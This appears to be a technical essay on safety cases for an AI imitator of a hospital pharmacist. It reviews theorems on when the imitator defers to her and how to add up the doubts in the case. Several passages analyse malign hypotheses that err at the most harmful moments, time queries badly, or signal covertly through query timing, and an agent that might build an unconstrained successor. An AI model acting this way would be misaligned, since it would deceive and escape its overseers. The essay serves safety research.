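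Ebtekar and Cohen get rid of w in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Suppose the agent gives a probability q to receiving −L at every step from now on. Its predicted value, scaled to a single step, is then at most

1 − (L + 1) × q.

The mentor takes over whenever the predicted value is −1 or less. The value must be that low once the probability q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is about two in a million when L is a million. The agent has a lot to lose from a new plan and little to gain, because its rewards are already near the top of the range it believes possible.

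A new event raises q because the prior contains programs that reproduce everything seen so far and then give −L once the event happens. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event from the record of actions, observations and rewards. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that depends on the programming language, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has.

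This guarantee holds for every possible record, not just with high probability, and it doesn't depend on the prior weight of the true environment or of the mentor. In that respect it is the strongest of these results for an assessor with one particular pharmacist in mind. The prior still matters through K, because the programming language determines which events are simple. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on which harms a short program can recognise.

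| Event | Can a short program recognise it? | What the theorem gives the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Approving daily methotrexate for the first time | Yes, if orders list the drug, the disease and how often to take it | If the pharmacist never approves such an order, neither does the agent |
| A patient's death | Yes, but patients die in every hospital | Very little once there have been many deaths |
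| Approving a dose that only an expert would find suspicious | No, the program would need much of the expert's knowledge | Nothing, unless L is astronomically large |
| A harm that leaves no trace in the record | No program can | Nothing |
| The millionth order | Yes | A call to the pharmacist for no good reason |

Even the simple events require an enormous L. A 100-bit program, about as long as a dozen characters of text, requires an L of at least 10³⁰ before allowing for C. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the expected number of times that the agent hands control to a mentor because it predicts a low value, but their bound is proportional to L. With L at 10³⁰, the bound is far too large to show that the agent would ever save the pharmacist any work.

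The mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn from her. In the version Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, these takeovers become rarer, but slowly. If the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, then around the millionth decision each takeover lasts about 230 steps, and the next starts about 100 steps after it ends. At 10,000 orders a year, the pharmacist would still be making about 70% of the decisions after a century. A designer could make the takeovers decline faster, but would have to redo the proof that the agent learns to perform as well as its mentor.

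The pharmacist's own mistakes weaken the guarantee. If she approves daily methotrexate even once, that event is no longer unprecedented. A larger L provides some margin. If L is a thousand times what the theorem requires, a mentor must cause the event 36 times before the agent can cause it.

### What separates this from imitation

An agent in golden handcuffs doesn't try to act as the pharmacist would. Cohen and Hutter illustrate the difference with their earlier agent and a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the designer makes the agent, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. Suppose the pharmacist approves half of all orders for some borderline dose, and the agent's reward rises with every order it approves. The agent could learn to approve nearly all of them, and the theorem wouldn't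 prevent this, because that dose has been approved before.

Ebtekar and Cohen show that the agent never takes an action to which every mentor gives a probability of zero, provided the mentors are short programs. To apply this to a human, the designer has to count "an action this person would never take" as a single event. A program that recognises all such actions may be nearly as long as a full description of the person's behaviour. Under a prior that favours short programs, a description of K bits has a weight of about 2 to the power −K, and L has to exceed 1 divided by that weight. The required L therefore depends again on the prior weight of the actual person, and by Christiano's guess about realistic models of humans, it would have more than 10¹³ digits.

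The design requires less of the mentor than some other designs do, because she only has to know one safe action rather than recognise every dangerous one. But Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, and that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs.

### Guarantees about the posterior

A hospital would probably have to train a neural network to estimate the probabilities that a guard needs, and the network might learn to mislead its users. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this risk. They propose training a predictor to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, without ever rewarding it for what happens after people use its answers. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by

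C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a disaster of the kind they consider would require many coordinated underestimates of harm. They argue that C is small because nothing in the training singles out the predictors that would cause such a disaster. They don't measure either number.

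The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by the truth. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, and they exclude honest mistakes that result from too little data. In the thousand-orders class, a perfect predictor would put the probability that the pharmacist refuses daily methotrexate at 10⁻⁷. That answer would be honest, but a guard that relied on it could still let through a fatal order. The guarantee protects against a guard that misrepresents its posterior, but the hospital also needs protection from a posterior that is wrong about its pharmacist.

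Engineers could combine this predictor with the more cautious rule. The predictor can estimate conditional probabilities, so they could use it to estimate the probability of harm under each hypothesis about the pharmacist, then base the guard's decision on the highest estimate instead of the average. They would have to decide which hypotheses to include and how improbable a hypothesis must be before the guard ignores it.

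## Demanding deferral that holds for every demonstrator in the class

An assessor could forbid the imitator from ignoring a hypothesis merely because the designer thinks it improbable. The safety case would then need a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every demonstrator in the class whatever the prior. Such a guarantee usually requires more queries, and the assessor has to judge whether the extra protection justifies them.

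### Reasons to ignore the weights

Averaging makes sense when gains in some cases can offset losses in others. The hospital copies only one pharmacist, so success with other pharmacists can't make up for failure with her.

The assessor would also struggle to check the prior. Anyone can look through a small class and see whether it includes a pharmacist who refuses only daily methotrexate, but deciding whether 10⁻⁷ is the right weight for her takes judgement. A worst-case bound makes that judgement unnecessary.

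An average error rate also doesn't show when the errors happen. Suppose an imitator wrongly approves one order in a million. If these errors are random, and one wrong approval in 1,000 is fatal, the imitator causes one death per billion orders. A malign hypothesis errs when an error does the most harm, so at the same error rate it could cause one death per million orders.

### Reasons to keep them

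A worst-case guarantee covers only the demonstrators in the class, and the designer chooses the class as well as the weights. Suppose the designer deletes the thousand refusing hypotheses from the thousand-orders class. An imitator that never queries then has a worst-case risk of zero, because the only remaining pharmacist approves everything. But the deletion doesn't make the imitator any safer for the hospital, whose own pharmacist may match one of the deleted hypotheses. An assessor who stops checking the weights has to check the class more carefully, and a missing hypothesis is easier to overlook than a small weight.

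Adding hypotheses can also force the imitator to query more often. Suppose the class includes every pharmacist who treats each kind of order differently on each day of the year. The hospital handles only 10,000 orders a year, but there are 365,000 combinations of kind and day, so nearly every order is the first of its combination. An imitator that must be safe for every such pharmacist has to query nearly every time. Nobody believes that a real pharmacist behaves like this, but the worst-case requirement applies to her as fully as to a believable one. Querying this often saves the real pharmacist almost no work, and the queries carry risks too.

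Both objections concern the class, which a Bayesian designer also has to choose, so neither supports the designer's particular weights. How much of a disadvantage a larger class is depends on how its hypotheses disagree.

### Answering correctly or not at all

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) surveys a model of learning called "knows what it knows". The learner faces a series of questions, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must answer each one correctly or say "I don't know". It finds out the right answer only when it says "I don't know". The imitator in the pharmacy is in much the same position.

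If the class contains N deterministic hypotheses and one of them is true, a simple elimination method is enough, and its proof uses no prior. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far. When the remaining hypotheses agree, it gives their answer, and when they disagree, it queries. The true hypothesis always remains, so any unanimous answer is correct. Each query eliminates at least one false hypothesis, because hypotheses that disagree can't all be right. Since N − 1 hypotheses are false, the learner makes at most N − 1 queries.

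For the thousand-orders class, N − 1 is 1,000, and an unlucky imitator needs all 1,000 queries. In other classes the bound is far too pessimistic. The class of all 2 to the power 1,000 rules for approving or refusing each kind of order is vastly larger, but it also needs only 1,000 queries, because there are only 1,000 kinds of order. If a designer instead wrote down 20 complete descriptions of how pharmacists work, the imitator would need at most 19 queries, however many kinds of order there were. Extra hypotheses therefore add no queries if they only recombine answers that the imitator would have to ask for anyway. They add many when they draw new distinctions between orders, as the pharmacist whose rules change daily does.

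Balsubramani also describes a class in which one of 2ⁿ possible inputs has a different answer from all the rest. A learner that always gives the common answer makes at most one mistake, but a learner that must never be wrong may have to query 2ⁿ − 1 times, more than a million when n is 20. The thousand-orders class, in which the one mistake kills someone, has almost the same structure.

### Pharmacists who vary

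Elimination doesn't work for a pharmacist who approves some kind of order 90% of the time, because a single decision can't rule out a hypothesis that gave it nonzero probability. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2018) covers this case. The learner starts with equal weights on K hypotheses and predicts with the posterior average, but only when every remaining hypothesis is close to that average. It drops a hypothesis once the probability that hypothesis gave the record falls below ρ times the probability the average gave it. By the same reasoning as for Theorem 2, the learner drops the true hypothesis with probability at most ρ.

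Lattimore and colleagues measure closeness by the squared Hellinger distance,

Σ (√p(a) − √q(a))²,

where p and q are two sets of probabilities for the actions a. If the pharmacist never takes some action, the distance between her probabilities and the learner's is at least the probability the learner gives to that action. A limit of η on the distance therefore also limits the chance of approving an order for daily methotrexate. With the constants from their proof, the number of queries is at most

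(10K / η) × ln(K / ρ)

with probability at least 1 − ρ.

With ten hypotheses, and η and ρ both at 0.01, this bound is about 69,000 queries, compared with nine if the hypotheses are deterministic. For the hospital, suppose the class has 1,001 hypotheses and the designer assigns half of the yearly limit of 10⁻⁴ to ρ and spreads the other half over 10,000 orders. Then η is 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the bound is about 3.4 × 10¹³ queries, or more than three billion years of orders. The cautious top-set imitator avoids the division by η for actions the pharmacist never takes, because it gives them exactly zero probability while the true hypothesis is in the top set.

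Lattimore and colleagues point out that their worst case arises only when a single hypothesis at a time differs from the average, so a real class might need far fewer queries. But their learner sees the outcome even after it predicts, whereas the imitator does not. For an infinite class, they give only a weight-dependent guarantee.

### Trading queries for mistakes

In 2010, Sayedi and co-authors worked out how many queries a learner can save if it may make up to k mistakes. Balsubramani reproduces their proof. The learner counts the remaining hypotheses that support each answer to a question. It queries if the smaller group has more than N^(k/(k + 1)) hypotheses, and otherwise gives the majority's answer.

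With 1,001 hypotheses and one permitted mistake, that threshold is about 32. Before the first mistake, each query eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most 31 queries. If the majority is then wrong, only the smaller side survives, which has at most 31 hypotheses, and elimination needs at most 30 more queries. Their general bound is

(k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1)),

or about 63 queries for one mistake and 30 for two.

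This trade-off is much less attractive in the thousand-orders class. There the smaller side of any question contains a single hypothesis, so the learner never queries. It approves every order, and the one mistake it may make is to approve daily methotrexate. The method saves queries by acting as if hypotheses that few others agree with are false, which is what the assessor wanted to rule out. It would suit errors that someone can correct. For example, a hospital might tolerate a few wrong refusals, which doctors would challenge, and no wrong approvals. But the method also requires someone to tell the learner when it has made a mistake.

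Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, find the best possible trade between mistakes and queries for each class. They treat learning as a game in which an opponent picks a question, the learner answers or queries, and the opponent then reveals any answer that still fits at least one hypothesis. Their extended Littlestone's dimension is the total number of mistakes and queries that the opponent can force on the best deterministic learner allowed k mistakes. For the thousand-orders class, it is 1,000 if k is zero and 1 if k is one. An assessor could in principle calculate this number for a proposed class before the imitator sees any of the pharmacist's decisions.

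They also study the case where the truth lies outside the class but differs from some hypothesis in it on at most l questions. For some finite classes, any learner that makes only finitely many queries must make at least l mistakes, because the opponent can save the exceptions until the learner stops asking.

### Christiano's hard case

In the 2021 discussion of the cautious imitator, Christiano described a case in which safety always requires many queries. There are N hypotheses and N decisions, each potentially catastrophic. At each decision, a different hypothesis disagrees with all the others. When the true hypothesis is the one that disagrees, the other N − 1 all predict the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, the hypothesis that disagrees is wrong. The imitator can't distinguish these situations in advance, so it has to keep querying until it reaches the decision where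 the true hypothesis disagrees with the rest. If the hypotheses have equal weights, each has a weight w of 1/N, so the number of queries grows as 1/w.

In the pharmacy, this is the class of pharmacists who each refuse exactly one kind of order. With 1,000 kinds, the worst case is 999 queries, because after 999 approvals only one hypothesis remains. Suppose the assessor cares only about the average number of queries under equal weights. Once the pharmacist refuses something, the imitator has found the true hypothesis and can stop, and on average this happens about halfway through. The exact average is

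(N − 1)(N + 2) / 2N,

which is about 500 when N is 1,000. Averaging has saved only half of the queries.

Averaging the risk eliminates even fewer questions. Each kind of order that the imitator approves without asking adds 1/N to the average risk, so to keep that average below 10⁻⁴, it can skip asking about at most one kind in 10,000. With 1,000 kinds, it must ask about all of them. So under equal weights, a prior-averaged guarantee in this class requires nearly as many questions as a worst-case one. It required few in the original thousand-orders class because the designer put 99.99% of the weight on a pharmacist who approves everything.

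Cohen agreed that the number of queries can't grow more slowly than 1/w in this case, but doubted that disagreements between real hypotheses would be so spread out. Malign hypotheses describe agents with goals, and some moments offer those agents much more than others. If many of the agents choose the same moment, a single query refutes all of their hypotheses. The agents could spread out their attempts until the humans tired of answering queries, but any agent that accepted a worse moment would be giving up some of its own gain to help the others.

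Christiano replied that a malign hypothesis should avoid erring when many others do, because the imitator will almost certainly query then. Suppose there are a billion competent malign hypotheses and the humans will answer only a billion queries. If there were still a good opportunity to err without triggering a query, one of the hypotheses should already have used it. Cohen answered that the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous, because any disagreement within the top set triggers a query. That is right about safety while the truth is in the set, but it leaves open how many queries the hospital would have to handle.

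### Kosoy's rule for querying

In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched a way to reduce the number of queries by assuming that malign hypotheses are rare. Let ε now be an upper limit on their total prior weight, and δ a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Suppose there are two actions and every hypothesis is deterministic. The imitator first discards all hypotheses with a prior weight below δ. At each decision, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses for each action. It takes the action with more weight if that action leads by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other action. Otherwise it queries.

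If one side leads by more than ε, removing every malign hypothesis couldn't reverse the result. The imitator therefore acts only when it would have taken the same action without those hypotheses. Kosoy assumes that a predictor with no malign hypotheses is safe, but would like a formal justification for this.

The number of queries comes from two stages. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only if the two sides are almost equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. This can happen only about log(1/ε) times before the surviving weight is down to around ε. After that, each query still eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more, which allows about ε/δ further queries. The total is roughly

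log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 10⁻³ and δ is 10⁻⁶, that is about 1,010 queries, whereas plain elimination could need almost a million. Christiano accepted the argument for deterministic humans but expected a version for variable humans to need about (ε/δ)² queries, which is a million in this example.

Kosoy's rule protects against malign hypotheses but not against hypotheses that are wrong through ignorance. In the thousand-orders class, with ε at 10⁻³, almost all of the weight is on hypotheses that predict the pharmacist will approve daily methotrexate, so the imitator approves it without a query. The hypothesis that the pharmacist approves everything isn't malign in any ordinary sense, but it makes the same fatal prediction. If the designer counted every hypothesis that gets methotrexate wrong as malign, ε would be almost 1, and the imitator would have to ask about every kind of order.

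Christiano mainly worried that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Under a simplicity prior, a malign program 100 bits shorter than the honest one has 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight. If both are about a trillion bits long, a 100-bit gap would not be surprising. Cohen pointed out that a single malign hypothesis takes only one query to refute, whatever its weight. Christiano answered that a program 100 bits shorter can be padded with useless bits in about 2¹⁰⁰ ways and still be simpler than the honest one. Cohen conceded this. At a billion queries a second, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take about 40 trillion years.

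Cohen nevertheless expected the ratio to be manageable, and even guessed that the honest program would be the shorter one. A malign program has to predict what the human would do and also determine when to deviate, so the predicting part alone should be simpler. Christiano objected that part of a program can be longer than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. For example, a short program that reasons about people might generate a longer program that faithfully simulates a person. Cohen's argument fits programs built by adding a malign module to an honest one, but nobody in the discussion showed that the simplest malign programs have that form.

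Kosoy suggested changing the prior to remove one advantage of malign hypotheses. The new prior would favour simple laws of physics, but would penalise complexity much less in the rules that locate the human's observations within the world those laws describe. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw. Kosoy thought most flaws would change ε and δ by similar factors and so leave ε/δ about the same. An assessor can't verify a bound on ε/δ from this exchange, so a safety case using Kosoy's rule would need separate evidence for one.

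### Asking about unfamiliar cases

The imitator can also decide when to ask by judging how similar a new order is to old ones, with no prior over pharmacists. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by n numbers, so the distance between any two situations can be measured. They assume local generalization, which means that if the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was. Their positive results hold for every pattern of danger that satisfies the assumption, which suits an assessor who can't list every hazard in advance.

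Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues' first result is discouraging. For any algorithm whose queries become a vanishing share of its decisions, the probability of catastrophe is close to 1 over a long enough run for some mentor and some pattern of danger, even though the mentor herself would never cause one. The proof places situations along a line and divides the line into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next.

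Suppose there are a million decisions, 10,000 sections and only 100 queries, and L is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 99% of the sections, and is wrong about half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only one in 40,000, but the agent makes almost half a million of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about four in a million.

The result changes if the mentor's rule belongs to a class simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, meaning an opponent can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner. The other is a finite VC dimension, together with a limit on how concentrated the situations can be. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of answers. The line with independent sections meets neither condition as the number of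 sections grows.

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a weight for each rule in a finite set that approximates the class, and lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action in a nearby situation, and it queries if she hasn't. The weights limit how often the agent errs, and the check limits how bad each error can be. Over T decisions, apart from constants and logarithms, its extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks as

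T^(−1/(2n + 1)),

while the number of queries grows as

T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)).

As T grows, the total extra risk and the share of decisions that need a query both tend to zero. The bound holds for every mentor in the class, so it is a worst-case guarantee.

But the rates are very slow. With one feature, the risk term reaches 10⁻⁴ at 10¹² decisions. With ten features, it takes 10⁸⁴ decisions, and in a run of one million the query term is still about 72% of decisions. The risk also falls only with the planned length of the run, T, and not as time passes within a run. This is because the designer fixes T in advance and uses it to set how close a situation must be to count as "nearby". A hospital could reduce the risk by setting T far above its real number of orders, but the agent would then ask about almost everything in its first year.

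Local generalization is a demanding assumption for prescriptions. An order for daily methotrexate may differ from a safe weekly order by one word, but the agent's measure of distance has to place them far apart. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues describe a similar problem with spots on X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would be close in size but need different treatment. A better description of the spots would put them far apart. The agent needs only the distances, not the description, but somebody still has to supply distances that reflect the danger.

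Plaut and colleagues show that the assumption can't simply be dropped. Suppose the mentor behaves differently only within one short interval of the line, and departing from her choice is always catastrophic. This class has a small VC dimension, and the situations can be spread evenly. Any algorithm whose share of queries vanishes is still nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, because it will probably never query inside that interval. A pharmacist who refuses one kind of order among very many is much like this mentor.

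The *Safe Learning* paper extends the positive result to irreversible dynamics, where each action affects which situations come next and nobody can reset the environment. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point and follows her own path, so an agent that enters a permanently bad state keeps losing reward relative to her for the rest of the run. Plaut and colleagues use the guarantee about catastrophe to bound how far the agent's path can drift from the mentor's, then convert this into a bound on lost reward. Over T decisions, the total loss and the number of queries both grow as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), so the average loss per decision tends to zero.

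For the hospital's claim, the guarantee about catastrophe matters more than the one about reward. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to be given the mentor's class, observe the whole situation and measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. They expect that starting with a record of past decisions could greatly improve the bounds, and a hospital would have such a record.

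### When an adversary can add orders

The elimination method is safe whatever orders arrive, but it can require deferring very often. Recent work studies a middle case, in which ordinary examples come independently from a fixed distribution and an adversary can insert any number of others. Every label is correct, and the learner never finds out which examples were inserted. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only on an ordinary example.

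Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, show how much it helps to know the distribution of ordinary examples. For a class with VC dimension d and any positive number β that the designer chooses, their learner makes at most

d × log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

mistakes in T rounds. Its expected number of abstentions on ordinary examples is at most 2T/β. With 10,000 orders, a VC dimension of 1 and β at 10,000, this allows 32 mistakes and only two unnecessary queries. To exclude even one mistake, β would have to be below 1/3, and the bound on abstentions would then exceed the number of orders.

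The total number of mistakes and counted abstentions rises sharply if the learner isn't given the distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that this total must then be at least of order √T, even for a class with VC dimension 1. The adversary in the proof divides the run into about √T blocks, only one of which contains ordinary examples, and makes all the blocks look equally genuine. Within a block, roughly one example in √T has the rarer label. An abstention has about one chance in √T of falling in the ordinary block, and an answer has a similar chance of being wrong. Information from one block doesn't help the learner in the next, so each of the T steps adds about 1/√T to the expected total.

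Blanchard and colleagues find how mistakes trade off against abstentions when an adversary fixes the insertions in advance. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, a learner can keep its mistakes to about T^α if it accepts about d × T^(1 − α) counted abstentions, and for some classes no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants, with T at 10,000 orders and d at 1, a learner could have 100 mistakes and 100 abstentions, or ten mistakes and 1,000 abstentions. To make only one mistake, it would have to abstain on nearly every order.

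A hospital could estimate the distribution of its ordinary orders from its own records, and an assessor could check that estimate without assuming anything about the pharmacist. But these guarantees apply to learners that are told the right answer after a mistake, and the imitator isn't told. The bounds also allow some mistakes. If a single wrong approval can kill, an imitator that must be safe for every pharmacist in the class still has to query whenever the hypotheses that fit the pharmacist's record disagree about approving the order.

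## Assembling the safety case and adding up what is unproven

The hospital's safety case combines a guarantee about when the imitator queries with claims about the pharmacist, the software and what happens after a query. Safety engineers usually write a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the claims that support it underneath and the evidence at the bottom. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a strict version called Assurance 2.0, in which the lower claims must imply the higher one outright, because a gap between them might hide a safety flaw.

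### The argument as a tree

The hospital's original claim counts only wrong approvals. An imitator could satisfy it while patients died waiting for answers to its queries, so the top claim has to cover harm from queries too. In the table, "doubt" is the probability that a claim is false, assuming the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Support | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the imitator causes no catastrophe this year, by acting or by querying | Claims 1 to 4 | To be calculated |
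| 1. The pharmacist's rule is in the hypothesis class | Judgement, with some measurement | 10⁻² |
| 2. Her rule stays in the top set all year | Theorem | 10⁻³ |
| 3. No query leads to irreversible harm | Measurement and judgement | 500 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4. She would not take a catastrophic action herself | Measurement and judgement | 10⁻⁵ |

Claims 1 to 4 imply the top claim because the imitator must either handle an order by itself or query. If it acts by itself while her rule is in the top set, it is no more likely than she is to approve the order. It could therefore give a fatal approval only where she might have given one too, which claim 4 makes very improbable. If it queries, claim 3 applies.

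The argument also depends on the software computing the posterior exactly and on nobody raising α during the year. Bloomfield and Rushby call such conditions side-claims and point out that they are logically no different from other subclaims. The table assigns no doubt to these conditions, which favours the designer.

Only claim 2 rests on a theorem. If the pharmacist's hypothesis has a prior weight w of 10⁻⁷ and α is 10⁻¹⁰, the chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most α/w, or 10⁻³. The theorem assumes claim 1, so it can't be evidence for that claim. The 1% doubt about claim 1 is a judgement, and a lenient one, because a small hypothesis class describes few real pharmacists.

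Measurements can look more relevant to these claims than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a piece of evidence measures from what its user wants it to prove. In their example, the US Army Air Force in the Second World War counted bullet holes in planes that had returned from battle and found more per square foot in the fuselage than in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. The imitator's query log has the same gap, because it lists the orders the imitator asked about, and a fatal approval would come from one it didn't ask about.

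A year without a catastrophe is also weak evidence for claim 1. One way to measure the strength of evidence E for a claim C, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Suppose a year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.998 if the pharmacist's rule is in the class and 0.9 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is only about 1.1, so such a year would reduce the doubt from 1% to about 0.9%.

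### Whether a query can do harm

Theorems about querying usually assume claim 3. Kosoy stated it openly when sketching a rule for querying in the 2021 discussion, assuming that if some behaviour is safe, replacing one of its predictions with a query can't make it unsafe. Kosoy added that people should question this assumption, but did not pursue the question there.

The assumption is false for some hospital orders. For example, an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis can't wait until morning. A query may also interrupt the pharmacist during another patient's emergency.

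Queries can also arrive all at once. Christiano asked whether many safe systems might stop and defer at the same moment, and Kosoy replied that people could begin with a single AI project instead of trillions of robots. Even a single imitator can cause a small version of the problem. If an update changes the format of doctors' orders, every order may be unfamiliar to the imitator, and it may send the pharmacist 200 in an hour when the hospital has already filled her day with other work. The hospital's estimate of the risk per query, based on ordinary days, would not apply to that hour.

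Demski objected that malign hypotheses could choose bad moments for queries. Cohen replied, in part, that an attacker gains less from the timing than it seems, because the imitator copies whatever the person would do if called at that moment. If a driver would crash on suddenly taking the wheel, every accurate hypothesis predicts the crash, and the car crashes whether or not it queries the driver. Cohen acknowledged that this is worse than the problem Demski described, so he wanted the driver to have a few seconds' warning.

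Demski doubted that this procedure was tight enough to defeat a clever malign hypothesis. Demski would have dropped the objection if the human were always driving and the software only chose which decisions to learn from, but then the human could never stop driving. The problem is easier in a pharmacy than in a car, since most orders can wait for the pharmacist to read the patient's record. When an order is urgent, though, the delay while she prepares is dangerous.

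Demski also objected that queries give malign hypotheses a channel to the outside world. A hypothesis can cause a query by disagreeing with the others, so it can send a signal by choosing when to disagree. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent hypothesis could exploit this.

Cohen replied that the channel carries very little information. A malign hypothesis can send only one signal before an answer refutes it. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Cohen wrote out the 20 binary digits for step 469,712 and asked what harm anyone could do after reading them. A longer message would need many hypotheses to cooperate, and any hypothesis with a different aim could garble it by making its own queries. Cohen doubted that even a billion well-timed queries could cause human extinction.

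For the pharmacy, choosing one order out of 10,000 conveys about 13 bits. If malign hypotheses controlled all 500 queries in a year, they could convey about 2,900 bits, or roughly 360 characters of text. That is enough for a short note, but to read it the pharmacist would have to know that the timing of her calls was a code. Cohen's reply is therefore convincing about messages in a job as narrow as this one. It doesn't answer the objection about bad moments, because a query that pulls her away from a dying patient does harm even if it conveys no message. At the end of the discussion, Demski still considered malign hypotheses' control over queries the main worry.

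The hospital can't establish a risk of 10⁻⁶ per query by counting harmless queries, because it would need about three million in a row, or 6,000 years at 500 a year. It could instead estimate the probability of each step that leads to harm. If one query in 100 concerns an urgent order, one urgent query in 100 gets no answer in time, and one such delay in 100 does irreversible harm, the risk per query is 10⁻⁶. A few months of records and some practice calls would give rough estimates of the first two probabilities. But each probability has to be estimated for cases where the earlier steps have already happened. If urgent orders arrive mostly at night, the hospital needs to know how often she answers at night rather than overall.

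The hospital also needs a rule for unanswered queries. The order should go to another pharmacist. The software must not record that pharmacist's decision, or the demonstrator's silence, as the demonstrator's choice. Otherwise the imitator would gradually learn to copy somebody else.

### Adding up the doubts

The top claim can fail only if at least one of the four claims fails, so its doubt is at most the sum of theirs. This is true even if the failures are related. Leaving out claim 4, which adds only 10⁻⁵, the total is

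0.01 + 0.001 + 500 × 0.000001 = 0.0115.

The hospital's limit is 0.0001, so the total is 115 times too high. The next table shows what happens if the designer improves different parts of the case.

| Version | Not in the class | Truth lost | Queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0115 |
| α a thousand times smaller, still 500 queries | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |
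| Worst-case guarantee, still 500 queries | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |
| Worst-case guarantee, 1,000 queries | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Doubt about the class ten times smaller | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |

Even a perfect theorem would lower the total by less than a tenth. A worst-case guarantee makes the prior weights irrelevant and removes the risk of losing the truth, but it covers only pharmacists in the class, so the largest term, the chance that her rule is outside the class, is unchanged. If the guarantee doubled the number of queries, half of the improvement would disappear. 500 queries at a risk of 10⁻⁶ each add up to five times the limit, so the case would fail even if it were certain that her rule was in the class.

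Most of the 0.0115 is doubt about whether the theorem applies to this pharmacist at all, so the figure isn't an estimate of how likely a patient is to die. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster, who can state a chance of sun and separately say how often such forecasts turn out to be right. If the theorem doesn't apply, the imitator might still get through the year safely. The sum treats catastrophe as certain in that case because the theorem no longer limits the risk, and in the example of the pharmacist who also refuses penicillin for allergic patients, the fatal approval was certain. To use a lower figure, the designer would need evidence about how imitators behave when the class leaves out their demonstrator. Even with no other doubts, the safety case would meet the limit only if such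 an imitator caused a catastrophe less than once in 100 years of use.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend adding doubts for general use, because it gives very low confidence in almost any large case and takes little account of how the argument works. They propose different calculations for different kinds of support. If two independent methods check the same claim, their doubts multiply, because the claim is in doubt only where both methods fail. In their example, testing leaves a doubt of 5% and an analysis of the code leaves 10%, so together they leave 0.5%. If the claims cover separate hazards, the right figure is an average weighted by the importance of each hazard.

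Whether doubts are added or multiplied can decide the outcome. Bloomfield and Rushby still accept the sum for some arguments, and it suits this one because the failure of any single claim would break the case. Multiplying the three doubts about the imitator would give 5 × 10⁻⁹, comfortably within the limit, but it would be a mistake because the claims don't back one another up. For example, if her rule isn't in the class, safe queries don't make up for it.

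### How published AI safety cases treat probabilities

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and co-authors published an influential guide to safety cases for advanced AI. Feakins and colleagues quote its definition of a safety case, in which the developer argues that a system is "unlikely to cause significant harm". The definition doesn't quantify "unlikely", and the guide defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A hospital would therefore have to set its own thresholds for probability and harm.

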